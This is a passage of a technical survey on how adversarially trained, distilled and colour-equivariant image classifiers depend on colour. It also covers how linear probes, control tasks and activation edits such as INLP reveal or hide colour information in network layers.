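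In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) tried random shifts of hue and saturation on each image, looking for one that would make the network fail. Under this attack, an ordinary VGG-16 got 5.7% of CIFAR-10 images right and a network trained to withstand small perturbations got 8.4%, where guessing would give 10%. Neither was close to invariant to colour. A VGG-16 trained on colour-shifted images got 69.1%. The test is harsh, because a single bad shift counts as a failure, and the first two networks differed in design, so the 2.7-point gap between them means little.

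### Hue rotation, greyscale and reversed colours

Ordinary classifiers also depend on hue, so they are a necessary baseline. In *Color-Dependent Prediction Stability of Popular CNN Image Classification Architectures*, Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues shifted the hue of ImageNet photographs in steps of 10 degrees. Across all the shifts, AlexNet lost an average of 41.5% of its accuracy, ResNet-18 21.4% and ResNet-50 11.3%. Most of the loss occurred within the first 30 degrees.

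Kihara and colleagues ran the most direct comparison with adversarial training. They trained nine versions of ResNet-34 and tested each on ImageNet photographs at ten hue angles, from 0 to 324 degrees in steps of 36. They also tested them on greyscale copies. One of the nine had adversarial training with a limit of 8/255, and another trained with random noise added to the images. A third trained on ordinary photographs together with copies repainted in the textures of artworks, a method that pushes networks to rely on shape. The accuracies of these three and the standard network were:

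| Training | Original photographs | Average over ten hue angles | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| With noise | 74.4% | 62.6% | 63.3% |
| With repainted copies | 72.2% | 62.3% | 62.5% |
| Adversarial | 66.0% | 50.6% | 49.5% |

The adversarially trained network had the largest drop under hue rotation of all nine networks. Averaged over the hue angles, it lost 15.4 points from its score on the original photographs, while the standard network lost 12.1. Removing colour altogether lowered their scores by 16.5 and 11.5 points respectively. The adversarially trained network's average under hue rotation was 11.2 points below the standard network's, but that gap exaggerates the effect of colour, because the network was already 7.9 points behind on the original photographs.

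Kihara and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine texture and, as a side effect, more on colour. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the extra colour detectors that other researchers have found in robust networks. The adversarially trained network had the strongest preference for shape of the nine, but this did not protect it either. When shape and texture pointed to different classes, it went by shape 57% of the time, compared with 21% for the standard network.

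The networks' training differed in two ways that weaken the comparison. The adversarially trained network made 50 passes through the training data, while the standard one made 120. Only the standard network was trained with RandAugment, a set of random image alterations that includes some colour changes, so it was exposed to altered colours that the other network was not.

The robustness of the adversarially trained network is also doubtful. Its accuracy of 66.0% on ordinary photographs is surprisingly high for a limit of 8/255. At the same limit, the ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) scored 42.1% and 54.5%. Kihara and colleagues also report that all their models collapse under attacks larger than 1/255. Their result is good evidence that this network was not invariant to colour,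 but weaker evidence that adversarial training caused the extra sensitivity.

An older experiment with a different colour change gave a similar result. In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) reversed every colour value about its average, which produces something like a photographic negative. Accuracy fell from 75.8% to 32.4% for a standard ResNet-50 and from 71.5% to 23.3% for an adversarially trained one. The paper described these losses, of 43 and 48 percentage points, as similar, but the robust network kept a smaller share of its original accuracy (33%, against 43% for the standard one). The same was true of AlexNet, where the robust version kept about 16% and the standard version about 23%. A negative also swaps light and dark, so these losses are not due to hue alone.

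### Flat colours and coloured borders

In earlier work, Carletti and colleagues gave classifiers images with nothing in them but a colour. They replaced every pixel of a test image with the average of all its pixels, which leaves a plain rectangle. A classifier that ignored both colour and brightness would have to give the same answer for every rectangle, and would score exactly what guessing gives. The accuracies for ResNet-18 were:

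| Length of perturbation in training | None (standard) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.0% | 16.7% | 15.6% | 17.6% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1% |

The robust networks on CIFAR-10 were clearly using the average colour, or at least its brightness. The standard network may still have used colour on real photographs, despite its 8.0% here. A rectangle with no texture is unlike anything it saw in training, and it may have put nearly all the rectangles in one or two wrong classes.

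On ImageNet, the differences were in the same direction but tiny. ResNet-50 scored 0.26% after standard training (132 of 50,000 test images) and 0.43% after adversarial training at length 5 (214 images), while guessing would score 0.1%. Average colour alone is a very weak clue to which of 1,000 classes a photograph belongs to, so this test can't show much about how colour affects a network's answers when the network can also use shapes.

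The second test kept the photograph and added a red, green, blue or white border. A border 5 pixels wide covers less than 9% of an ImageNet picture and would not confuse a person. Carletti and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy more than twice as much in the robust networks as in the standard ones. The drop also varied more with the border's colour in the robust networks. That variation concerns colour, but the larger overall drop could have other causes, since a border also adds four long, straight edges and hides part of the scene.

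### Why an attack can make a nuisance cue worth using

Moayeri and colleagues give a reason to expect adversarial training to increase a model's use of nuisance cues. They analyse a linear model that predicts a number y as θ · x, where x lists the input properties and θ their weights. Core properties determine y, apart from random noise. Spurious properties are correlated with the core ones but add no information about y once those are known. Without an attacker, the best model puts no weight on the spurious properties.

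Now let an attacker add δ to the input, with its size limited to ε. The attacker does the most harm by pushing the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong, so the squared error becomes

( |y − θ · x| + ε ‖θ‖_q )²

The term ‖θ‖_q is the size of the weights, and how it is measured depends on the limit on the attacker. If the limit is on the sum of all the changes (an ℓ1 attack), the term is the largest absolute weight, because the attacker does best by changing only the property with that weight. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change (ℓ2), the term is the Euclidean length of the weights. If the limit is on the largest single change (ℓ∞), the term is the sum of the absolute weights, because the attacker can change every property up to the limit at once.

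When the data follow a bell curve, the average loss is

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε ‖θ‖_q)²

where σ is the model's typical error without an attack, c₁ is √(2/π), or about 0.8, and c₂ is 1 − c₁². Adversarial training therefore accepts a somewhat larger σ if that reduces ‖θ‖_q enough. Moving weight from a core property to a spurious one can do this.

Suppose a model has one core and one spurious property that usually take the same value. It can put a weight of 1 on the core property, or it can let each contribute half of the prediction. If the spurious property's values are three times as large, it needs only a third of the weight to contribute its half. The size of the weights in each case is:

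| Attack | All weight on the core property | Split, equal scale | Split, spurious values three times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, splitting the weight helps because the attacker has to spread a fixed budget over more properties. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the attacker can change every property by the full budget, so the spurious property is useful only if its values are larger than those of the core one and therefore harder to disturb.

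Moayeri and colleagues confirmed this numerically with two core and three spurious properties. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the spurious properties' share of the squared weights rose with ε. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it rose only when the spurious properties were scaled up. When the researchers broke the spurious correlations, models that had used all five properties did worse than models restricted to the two core ones.

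They acknowledge that the theory treats core and spurious properties as separate parts of the input. That suits a background better than a colour, which shares its pixels with the object's shape. This may be less of a problem for ℓ2 attacks, because Euclidean length does not depend on the choice of axes, so an overall tint can be one axis and the pattern of edges can occupy others. But the argument is still about a linear model predicting a number, and it applies only to cues correlated with the core properties. If colour is unrelated to the label, giving it some of the weight only adds error.

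### Twenty robust networks and their backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether real classifiers behave like this, using twenty adversarially trained networks. These were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, each with one of five sizes of ℓ2 attack or five of ℓ∞ attack. Most of the tests used the background as the nuisance cue.

Reliance on the background was tested on ImageNet-9 by replacing each object's background with one from the same category or one from a random category, and measuring the difference in accuracy. This difference was larger than in standard networks for nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks, but for only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones. The standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the backgrounds were random instead of from the same category, and the ResNet-50 with the strongest ℓ2 training lost 18.9%.

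On Waterbirds, they trained a new head on each frozen extractor, using the biased training set. All ten ℓ2-trained extractors and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones showed a larger gap between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds than standard networks did. This difference between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training is roughly what the theory predicts.

Robust networks are less accurate in general, but they lost additional accuracy only on images that broke correlations in the training data. As training attacks grew stronger, accuracy on ImageNet-C, where noise and blur damage object and background alike, fell in proportion to accuracy on ordinary photographs. Accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places, fell more than proportionally.

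In a few of the wider networks that Moayeri and colleagues added later, ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds, which they say their theory does not explain.

Only one of their experiments made colour the cue, and it used standard training. They tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green by raising one colour channel by 0.25, so that each tint was correlated with one half of the classes. The stronger this correlation was in training, the better the networks withstood attacks on test images with the same correlation. The benefit was up to four times as large under attack as on ordinary images. An attacker can barely alter such a tint, because adding it changes a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of up to 8, well beyond the usual limits on attacks. The experiment shows that relying on a predictive colour can help a network withstand attacks, but not that adversarial training makes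 a network use colour.

### Networks that imitate a colour-blind teacher

Other methods do make a classifier's answers much less sensitive to colour, and for these it is reasonable to ask where the change happens. Two of Kihara and colleagues' nine networks learned partly or wholly by imitating an event-camera network. They obtained the teacher ready-made from earlier work, in which researchers had shown the ImageNet photographs on a monitor and recorded the screen with an event camera. Because the camera registers only changes in brightness, the teacher never saw colour. The student saw the ordinary colour photographs and minimised

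(1 − α) × (loss on the true label) + α T² × (distance from the teacher's class probabilities)

where T = 3 is a constant that softens the probabilities of both networks. One student used α = 0.2, a mixture of true labels and the teacher's probabilities, or soft labels. The other used α = 1, soft labels alone. As a control, Kihara and colleagues trained a further student with α = 0.2 whose teacher had seen only drawings of the edges in each photograph.

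| Network | Original photographs | Average over ten hue angles | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Event teacher, mixed labels | 69.7% | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| Event teacher, soft labels only | 53.5% | 52.4% | 52.6% |
| Edge-drawing teacher, mixed labels | 71.1% | 66.1% | 65.1% |

The student with mixed labels lost 5.1 points without colour, less than half the standard network's loss. The student with soft labels alone lost 0.9, but it was a much worse classifier overall. The edge-drawing teacher worked about as well as the event-camera teacher, so the benefit for colour seems to come from the teacher's input having no colour. The advantage also held under a longer and more modern training procedure, where hue rotation lowered the standard network's accuracy by about 12 points and the event-trained student's by about 5.

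The second term of the loss compares only class probabilities, so either a stable extractor or a head that cancels colour could satisfy it. Kihara and colleagues argue that the extractor is stable, particularly in its earliest layers. They displayed the activations of the first few layers while changing an image's hue, and marked the channels that changed substantially. They marked many channels in the standard network but only a few in the student trained with soft labels alone.

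The first-layer filters support this for the same student. Each filter has separate weights for red, green and blue. If the three sets are identical, the filter responds to the sum of the three values, so it responds the same way to a colour and an equally bright grey. The average correlation between the sets was 0.549 in the standard network and 0.747 in the student with soft labels alone, so the student's filters were closer to colour-blind.

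However, the student with mixed labels, which is the more useful classifier of the two, had a correlation of 0.544, practically the same as the standard network. Its first layer is apparently as sensitive to colour as usual, so its reduced sensitivity must come mostly from later layers.

Kihara and colleagues tried to locate the change by comparing the filters of different networks layer by layer. In the first group of layers after the initial one, the two event-trained students were slightly more similar to each other (0.161) than to the other networks (0.135 to 0.144). This difference disappeared in the deeper groups, so they concluded that the change is mainly in the early layers. The evidence is weak because the differences are small, and two networks can do the same computation with their channels in a different order, which this measure would count as dissimilar. The measure also compares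 weights, not how much the activations change with hue. Nobody has reported how much hue changes the features just before the mixed-label student's head, so the head could still be cancelling part of the effect.

### Networks with colour invariance built in

With colour-equivariant convolutions, the designer decides where invariance begins. Lengyel and colleagues apply each first-layer filter in several versions, usually three, with its colours turned by 0, 120 and 240 degrees. For a pixel's colour f, a filter's weights ψ and a hue rotation H,

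(H f) · ψ = f · (H⁻¹ ψ)

because a rotation keeps lengths and angles unchanged. Turning the image's hue therefore has the same effect as turning the filter's colours the other way. If the turn is 120 degrees, the three versions of the filter give the same three responses as before, in a different order. Later layers preserve this arrangement, so the activations still reflect the hue but do so in a predictable way, which is what "equivariant" means.

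To get invariance, the network keeps only the largest of the three responses. Their order no longer matters after this pooling step, so every later layer is invariant to turns of 120 degrees. Lengyel and colleagues pooled just before the head in some networks and after the first, second or third of ResNet-18's four stages in others. Both give extractor-level invariance, but early pooling leaves the later layers with less information about colour. Late pooling tended to work better on datasets where colour helped to identify the class.

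The invariance is only approximate for other angles. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 69.7% to an average of 54.7% under hue shifts, while the accuracy of a version that pooled after the second stage fell from 70.0% to 62.3%.

Lengyel and colleagues also removed the pooling step and passed all the responses to the head. A linear head could have made its scores invariant to 120-degree hue rotations, without extra parameters, by giving the three versions of each feature equal weights. It did not learn to do so under standard training, and the network became as sensitive to hue as an ordinary one. This is not surprising where colour helps predict the label, since weighting the three versions differently can then improve the predictions.

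O'Mahony, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2024), in *Color Equivariant Network*, built a similar network that shifts the hue of the image instead of the filters. They trained it on handwritten digits in hues from 0 to 240 degrees and tested it on the remaining hues. Its error rate was 1.8% on both familiar and unfamiliar hues, while an ordinary network's rose from 1.5% to 57.4%. Lengyel and colleagues' design did equally well when it stayed equivariant throughout, but with early pooling its error rose from 2.8% to 5.1%. O'Mahony and colleagues also displayed the networks' inner activations. Their own network's activations shifted with the digit's hue, while the early-pooling network's hardly changed.

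Random colour changes during training achieve more than the built-in design alone. Lengyel and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18, trained this way, scored 69.4% on ImageNet and 67.1% under hue shifts. But this network has no pooling step to fix where the invariance begins, and its training loss depends only on the class scores, so its stable predictions could come from the extractor, the head or both.

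## What a probe for colour can and cannot show

Researchers who want to know where a classifier stops depending on colour usually start by training a linear probe to predict an image's colour from its features. The probe's score alone does not show whether the extractor kept or removed colour, because the score also depends on how the features encode colour and on the probe's design. A probe can also sometimes infer the colour from other information in the features.

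### Training a probe on each layer

The practice of probing a network layer by layer goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They froze the network and fitted a separate classifier to the activations h of each layer:

softmax(V h + c)

The softmax turns scores into probabilities, and training adjusts only V and c. Their probes predicted the network's own classes, but the method works for any label, including colour. Training a linear classifier with the usual loss is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

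Early layers have too many activations for a probe to use each one separately in practice. One block of ResNet-50 outputs 256 channels at each of 28 × 28 positions, or 200,704 numbers, so a probe for ten colours would need about two million weights. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over all positions, which leaves 256 numbers and 2,560 weights. Averaging discards where in the picture a colour was and weights each part of the picture by its area.

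A probe's result can depend on how the model's output is pooled into one vector. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, trained probes on eleven vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and process them together. One probe predicted the colour of the main object and another the colour of the background. In models trained on captioned images, the object probe was 12 to 14 points more accurate than the background probe. In two models trained to fill in missing patches, the gap was at most 2 points. But Igali and Shamoi averaged over all patches for the patch-filling models and used a single summary vector for the caption-trained ones, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from the pooling.

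A probe with many weights can memorise its training images. The usual precautions are to penalise large weights and to test the probe on images it has not seen. If several photographs show the same object, they should all go in either the training set or the test set, or the probe can score well by recognising the object.

The probe's score should be compared with chance, which is 1/K when K colours are equally common. If some colours are more common than others, a probe can beat 1/K by always giving the most common one. Deng and colleagues trained probes for pale skin on twelve CelebA extractors, and all scored between 95.8% and 96.0%. Such high, similar scores probably mean that few of the faces have pale skin and the probes nearly always answered "no". Balanced accuracy, which Igali and Shamoi used, avoids this problem by computing accuracy for each colour separately and then averaging.

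### How colour can become unreadable without being lost

The rule that a layer cannot add information is called the data-processing inequality. For a cue n, it reads

I(n; h₁) ≥ I(n; h₂) ≥ … ≥ I(n; φ(x))

A linear probe can be more accurate on later layers even though they contain no more information about the class than the pixels do. Alain and Bengio's probes for the ImageNet class had an error rate of 99% on the pixels, 94% after the first block of ResNet-50 and 31% after the last. The error fell because the later layers put the information into a form that a linear classifier could use.

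Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give the relation between the probe's loss and the information in a layer. With the terms rearranged, it is

I(n; h) = H(n) − L + D

H(n) is the uncertainty about the colour before seeing the features, and L is the probe's average loss on new images, in bits. D measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the best possible ones given h. It is never negative, and nobody can measure it directly, so H(n) − L is only a lower limit on the information h contains about colour.

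Ten equally common colours have an uncertainty of 3.32 bits. If the probe's loss is 1 bit at some layer, that layer holds at least 2.32 bits of information about colour. If the loss is 2 bits at the next layer, the lower limit drops to 1.32 bits. The next layer may have lost 1 bit of information about colour, or it may have lost none while D grew by 1 bit. Apart from sampling error, the lower limit can rise from one layer to the next only if D shrinks.

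An example with four birds, one for each combination of type and colour, is enough to show this. Let a be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let q be 1 for a red bird and −1 for a blue one. Layer 1 holds a and q. Layer 2 keeps a and replaces q with the product a × q. Layer 3 keeps a and multiplies it by that product, which gives q again because a² = 1.

| Bird | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
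|---|---|---|---|
| Red waterbird | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Blue waterbird | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Red landbird | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Blue landbird | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |

In layers 1 and 3, the second number is the colour, and a linear probe recovers it perfectly. In layer 2, the birds are red when the two numbers match and blue when they differ, which is an XOR (exclusive or) pattern. No linear probe can separate them. For any weights v₁ and v₂ and constant c, the two red birds' scores add up to 2c, and so do the two blue birds'. A probe that gave both red birds positive scores and both blue birds negative scores would need 2c to be both positive and negative. The usual loss is lowest when both weights are zero, and a probe with those weights does no better than guessing.

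Probe accuracy therefore goes from 100% to 50% and back to 100%, even though every layer contains exactly 1 bit of information about colour. Ordinary layers can compute the product, since for these values it equals ReLU(a + q) + ReLU(−a − q) − 1.

A linear probe can also miss information that is still present in a trained network. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, probed a 24-layer speech model for which word a recording contained. The linear probe's estimate of the information peaked in the middle layers. The estimates were higher when they used all the layers after the probed one as the probe and trained them too.

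### Nonlinear probes

A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product in layer 2 and read the colour. Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, because it minimises D. They also point out that if a network never gives two inputs the same activations, its layers contain all the information in the input, however scrambled. An image classifier can give different images the same activations, since ReLU and pooling discard differences, but a strong enough probe may still find colour in almost any layer.

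The right probe therefore depends on the question. If there is a hidden layer between the features and the next classifier, that classifier can use colour encoded in XOR form. If the next classifier is a linear head on φ(x), a linear probe on φ(x) is a better guide to what the head could learn to classify, because both are linear. A claim that an extractor has removed colour must be tested with the strongest available probe.

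### Pixels and untrained networks as baselines

A probe on the raw pixels shows how much colour information a linear probe can read from the network's input. If a probe on a later layer scores no higher, the network has not made colour easier to read at that layer. The pixels contain all the colour information, so a low score on them also shows the limits of the probe, as it did in Yan and Huang's ranking of hue shifts.

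An untrained network of the same design shows how much a probe can recover before the network has learned anything. Alain and Bengio found that random layers cut a class probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. A colour probe already scored perfectly on Hermann and Lampinen's untrained ResNet-50, so a perfect score after training would not be evidence of learning.

Comparing trained networks with randomly weighted ones also helps interpret losses of information. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* reports how well a decoder could rebuild small patches of each layer's input from its output, in nine networks trained on ImageNet. In seven of them, excluding filters that cover a single position, the decoder recovered nearly all of the variance at the first layer but only 10% to 40% at the last. How much a layer compressed its input predicted this share more consistently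 than depth did, and the gap between trained and random weights varied by architecture. Some loss with depth therefore comes from the network's design. The scores cover everything in a patch, so they do not show what happens to colour specifically.

An untrained network is an imperfect baseline because training changes several things at once, and the comparison shows only their net effect. In the same experiments, giving random weights the singular vectors of the trained weights (the directions they respond to) tended to raise the score, while giving them the singular values (the strengths of those responses) lowered it.

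### Random labels and description length

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check on how much a probe can learn by memorising. They worked with a language model called ELMo, which turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained probes to name the word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. A probe can only succeed at this by recognising words and memorising their labels. The accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task is the probe's selectivity:

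| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was no better than the linear one at the real task but far better at memorising. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably help. Ranking layers by selectivity can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

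For birds, the equivalent control would assign each species a random colour name and test the probe on new photographs of the same species. If the probe does well on this control, its score on real colours may also come from identifying the species and matching it to its usual colour.

A weakness of the control is that its accuracy depends on the features as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a randomly initialised model, and therefore rejects the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Two layers may therefore differ in selectivity because one of them makes species easier to recognise.

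Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the features. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in portions. The first t₁ labels cost log₂ K bits each, as if by guessing among K colours. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to compress the next portion, and so on. The total is

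t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label given features)

where the sum runs over all later labels, and p comes from the latest probe. If colour is laid out simply in the features, the probe learns it from a few images and the rest cost little. If the probe needs thousands of examples to reach the same accuracy, the total is large.

On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But the description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels, was 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten. Description length still depends on the kind of probe, so a long one can mean that colour is hard to extract rather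 than absent.

### Reading the colour off the class

None of these controls removes the most serious problem for probes on biased data. If colour goes with the class, a probe can predict the colour by recognising the class. Deng and colleagues set out the reason in terms of averages. Let μ(s) be the average features of all images with cue value s, and μ(c, s) the average for those that also belong to class c. Then

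μ(s) = Σ_c P(c given s) μ(c, s)

The average features for two cue values can differ because the cue changes the features within a class, or because the classes occur in different proportions at each value.

The training images of Waterbirds show how large the second effect can be. Of the 1,241 images with a water background, 85.2% show waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of the 3,554 with a land background. Suppose an extractor has removed the background completely, so that μ(c, s) depends only on the type of bird. The difference between the averages for water and land is then

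0.836 × (average for waterbirds − average for landbirds)

The direction that seems to represent the background is the one that separates waterbirds from landbirds. A probe that predicts "water" for every waterbird and "land" for every landbird would get 95% of these backgrounds right, compared with 74% for always predicting "land". It could do this even if the features contained no information about the background beyond what the type of bird implies.

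The remedy is to test the probe, and preferably train it too, on data in which each class has each cue value equally often. A probe that relies only on the class then scores 50%. Worst-group accuracy also exposes such a probe, because it would get the background wrong for every waterbird on land. Izmailov and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% for backgrounds, so the type of bird cannot explain their result. Deng and colleagues reported a plain accuracy of 92.5% for gender in a Group DRO network, and they acknowledge that the correlation with hair colour affects this figure.

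When balanced data are scarce, a control probe trained on shuffled labels helps. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict from a language model's inner states whether it will recover the right answer. A probe could predict this from a state's position alone, so the control probe was trained on real labels shuffled among states at the same position. For colour, we would shuffle the colour labels among images of the same class. The control probe could still learn which colour is typical of each class, so any advantage of the real probe must come from colour information beyond what the class predicts.

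Balancing colour across classes matters even if the features show colour clearly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use class features even when the colour features alone would give 100% accuracy. Their proof covers probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression also approaches this maximum-margin solution under mild conditions if it trains long enough on separable data.

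For example, suppose most red images have a colour value of 1 and a class value of 1, while a few have a colour value of 3 and a class value of −1, and blue images have the same values with the signs reversed. A probe that uses only colour separates red from blue with a margin of 1. Giving equal weight to colour and class raises the margin to 1.41, so a probe trained to maximise the margin will use both. It still classifies every image's colour correctly, but its weight vector points partly along class.

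Matching averages do not prove that a layer has discarded a cue. In layer 2 of the four-bird example, red and blue birds have the same average, (0, 0). Deng and colleagues added a penalty to Group DRO that pulled the average features of men and women together within each hair-colour class. Their measure of the distance fell from 0.074 to practically zero, but a linear probe still identified gender with 72.2% accuracy.

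### Canonical colour in grey photographs

A probe can even predict colours that are not in the image. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) studied canonical colour, the colour an object typically has, such as yellow for a banana. They collected up to five photographs of each of 708 kinds of object and assigned each kind to one of ten colours. They then converted the photographs to greyscale and equalised their histograms, which spreads the brightness values evenly so a pale object no longer stands out as pale.

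They gave these images to five pretrained vision transformers, averaged the activations over patches in each layer, and trained linear probes with a penalty on large weights. No kind of object appeared in both the probe's training set and its test set, so the probe could not simply memorise that bananas are yellow. White was the most common colour, with 99 kinds of object, so always answering "white" would score 13.98%.

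On grey images, probes at the best layer of each of the five networks correctly predicted the canonical colour of 40.2% to 43.8% of the objects. These differences are too small to rank the networks. Accuracy was 33 to 40 percentage points higher on the original colour photographs. In four sizes of the DINOv2 network, equalising the histograms lowered accuracy by about 4 to 5 points compared with plain grey images.

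To check that no visible colour had survived, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva converted pairs of photographs to grey. The second photograph in each pair had shown the same object as the first, but in an unusual colour. Probes for the unusual colour scored close to the baseline of always giving the most common answer, while probes for the canonical colour scored well above that baseline on both versions.

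Accuracy for canonical colour mostly rose from the early layers to the middle ones. In some networks it fell near the end, most clearly in ViT-MAE, which learns by filling in missing patches. A second set of probes, which predicted the kind of object, improved with depth in all five networks. Layers that were better for one task tended to be better for the other. In the later layers of four networks, about 55% to 65% of the colour probe's predictions matched the canonical colour of whatever object the other probe predicted. The colour information seems to come largely from recognising the object, or at least its general type.

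A colour probe can succeed on a feature extractor that is invariant to colour. If a network turned every image grey before its first layer, recolouring a photograph without changing its brightness would not change any feature, yet a probe could still predict "yellow" for a banana. A colour probe on a robust classifier therefore needs either a comparison with the same probe on grey images or test images whose colours are independent of the objects.

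Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva also compared three pairs of vision networks, from before and after joint training with a language model. In two of the pairs, joint training made canonical colour harder to read from the vision network. But probes on the language model's layers made up much of the drop, in one pair from the first layer onwards. With a blank image, the probes scored about the baseline, so the recovery depended on the picture. The language model received information about the picture only through the vision network, which must therefore have kept enough to identify the object, if not the colour itself. The researchers describe the results as consistent with a change in the format of the information and not with its removal.

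### What a probe leaves open

A successful probe, even with every control in place, does not show that the head uses colour, because the probe learns its weights independently of W. In the earlier example of two features that both respond to water, a probe can add the features and detect the water even though the head's opposite weights cancel their responses.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probes detect only information that a network needs for its task. They used networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained some of them only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 80% to 83% for networks trained on the same amount of text in mixed tenses. It was only 60%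 to 63% for networks that started with random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, so much of the tense information came from the pretrained vectors. A pretrained image extractor could likewise carry colour information into a new task.

A failed probe also does not show that colour is absent, or even that it has no effect on the classifier's answer. The probe may have had too few images or too strong a penalty, or pooling may have averaged the colour away. Layer 2 of the four-bird example has none of these problems, yet a linear probe there still does no better than chance. A head with weights of 1 and 2 on that layer's two numbers would nevertheless classify both red birds correctly and both blue birds wrongly, and recolouring any of the four would change its predicted label.

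## What removing features or directions shows

A successful probe doesn't show whether the classifier itself uses colour. To find out, researchers edit the activations and measure how the class scores change. They split the network at some layer, so that f(x) = g(h), where h is the activations at that layer and g is everything after it. They then replace h with an edited version h̃ and compare g(h̃) with g(h).

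### Deleting a channel or a direction

The simplest edit deletes one channel by fixing its activation at a constant m for every image. At the last layer, this changes the lead of class i over class j by

(w_ik − w_jk)(m − φ_k)

where w_ik is class i's weight on channel k. If m is zero, the edit removes the channel's usual level along with its variation between images, which shifts the scores by an amount that has nothing to do with colour. Setting m to the channel's average avoids this.

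Deleting a channel that carries a cue can make a classifier depend more on that cue. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, gives an example with two channels that hold 10b + f and −b + f, where b is the background and f the foreground. A head with weights of 1/11 and 10/11 outputs exactly f. Deleting the second channel changes the output to (10b + f)/11, which is mostly background.

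How much a channel varies is also a poor guide to the effect of deleting it. Shu deleted channels from ImageNet networks, adjusted the remaining weights to compensate, and then restored the deleted channels one at a time. At one layer of ResNet-50, how much of the next layer's output a channel restored had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the variation it did not share with the remaining channels. The correlation rose to 0.997 with a formula that included the next layer's weights, but fell to 0.330 when the formula left out how the contributions reinforce or cancel one another.

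In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) change one weight of a trained network. They treat the cue as a class, look for the connection most specific to it, and reset that connection's weight so that it no longer helps to recognise the cue. They report that this performs competitively with methods that retrain the network. A cue's influence may therefore pass largely through one connection, but the features can still contain information about the cue after such an edit.

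A property often corresponds to a direction that runs across many channels. Projection removes the part of the activations that lies along such a direction:

h̃ = h − (u · h) u

Here u is a vector of length 1. It usually points from the average activation for images without the cue to the average for images with it, or along a probe's weight vector.

A new probe can often still read the cue from the directions that are left. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) therefore repeats the step. It trains a probe, projects out its weight vector, trains another probe on the result, and stops when a probe does no better than guessing. After k rounds,

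h̃ = P_k … P₂ P₁ h, with P_i = I − v_i v_iᵀ

where v_i is the weight vector of the i-th probe, scaled to length 1. This can remove a great deal besides the cue. *LEACE* (2023) reports 20 rounds of INLP on BERT, a language model, to remove information about each word's part of speech. The procedure took out 360 of 768 dimensions, and a probe could still beat the most common answer.

### Least-squares concept erasure

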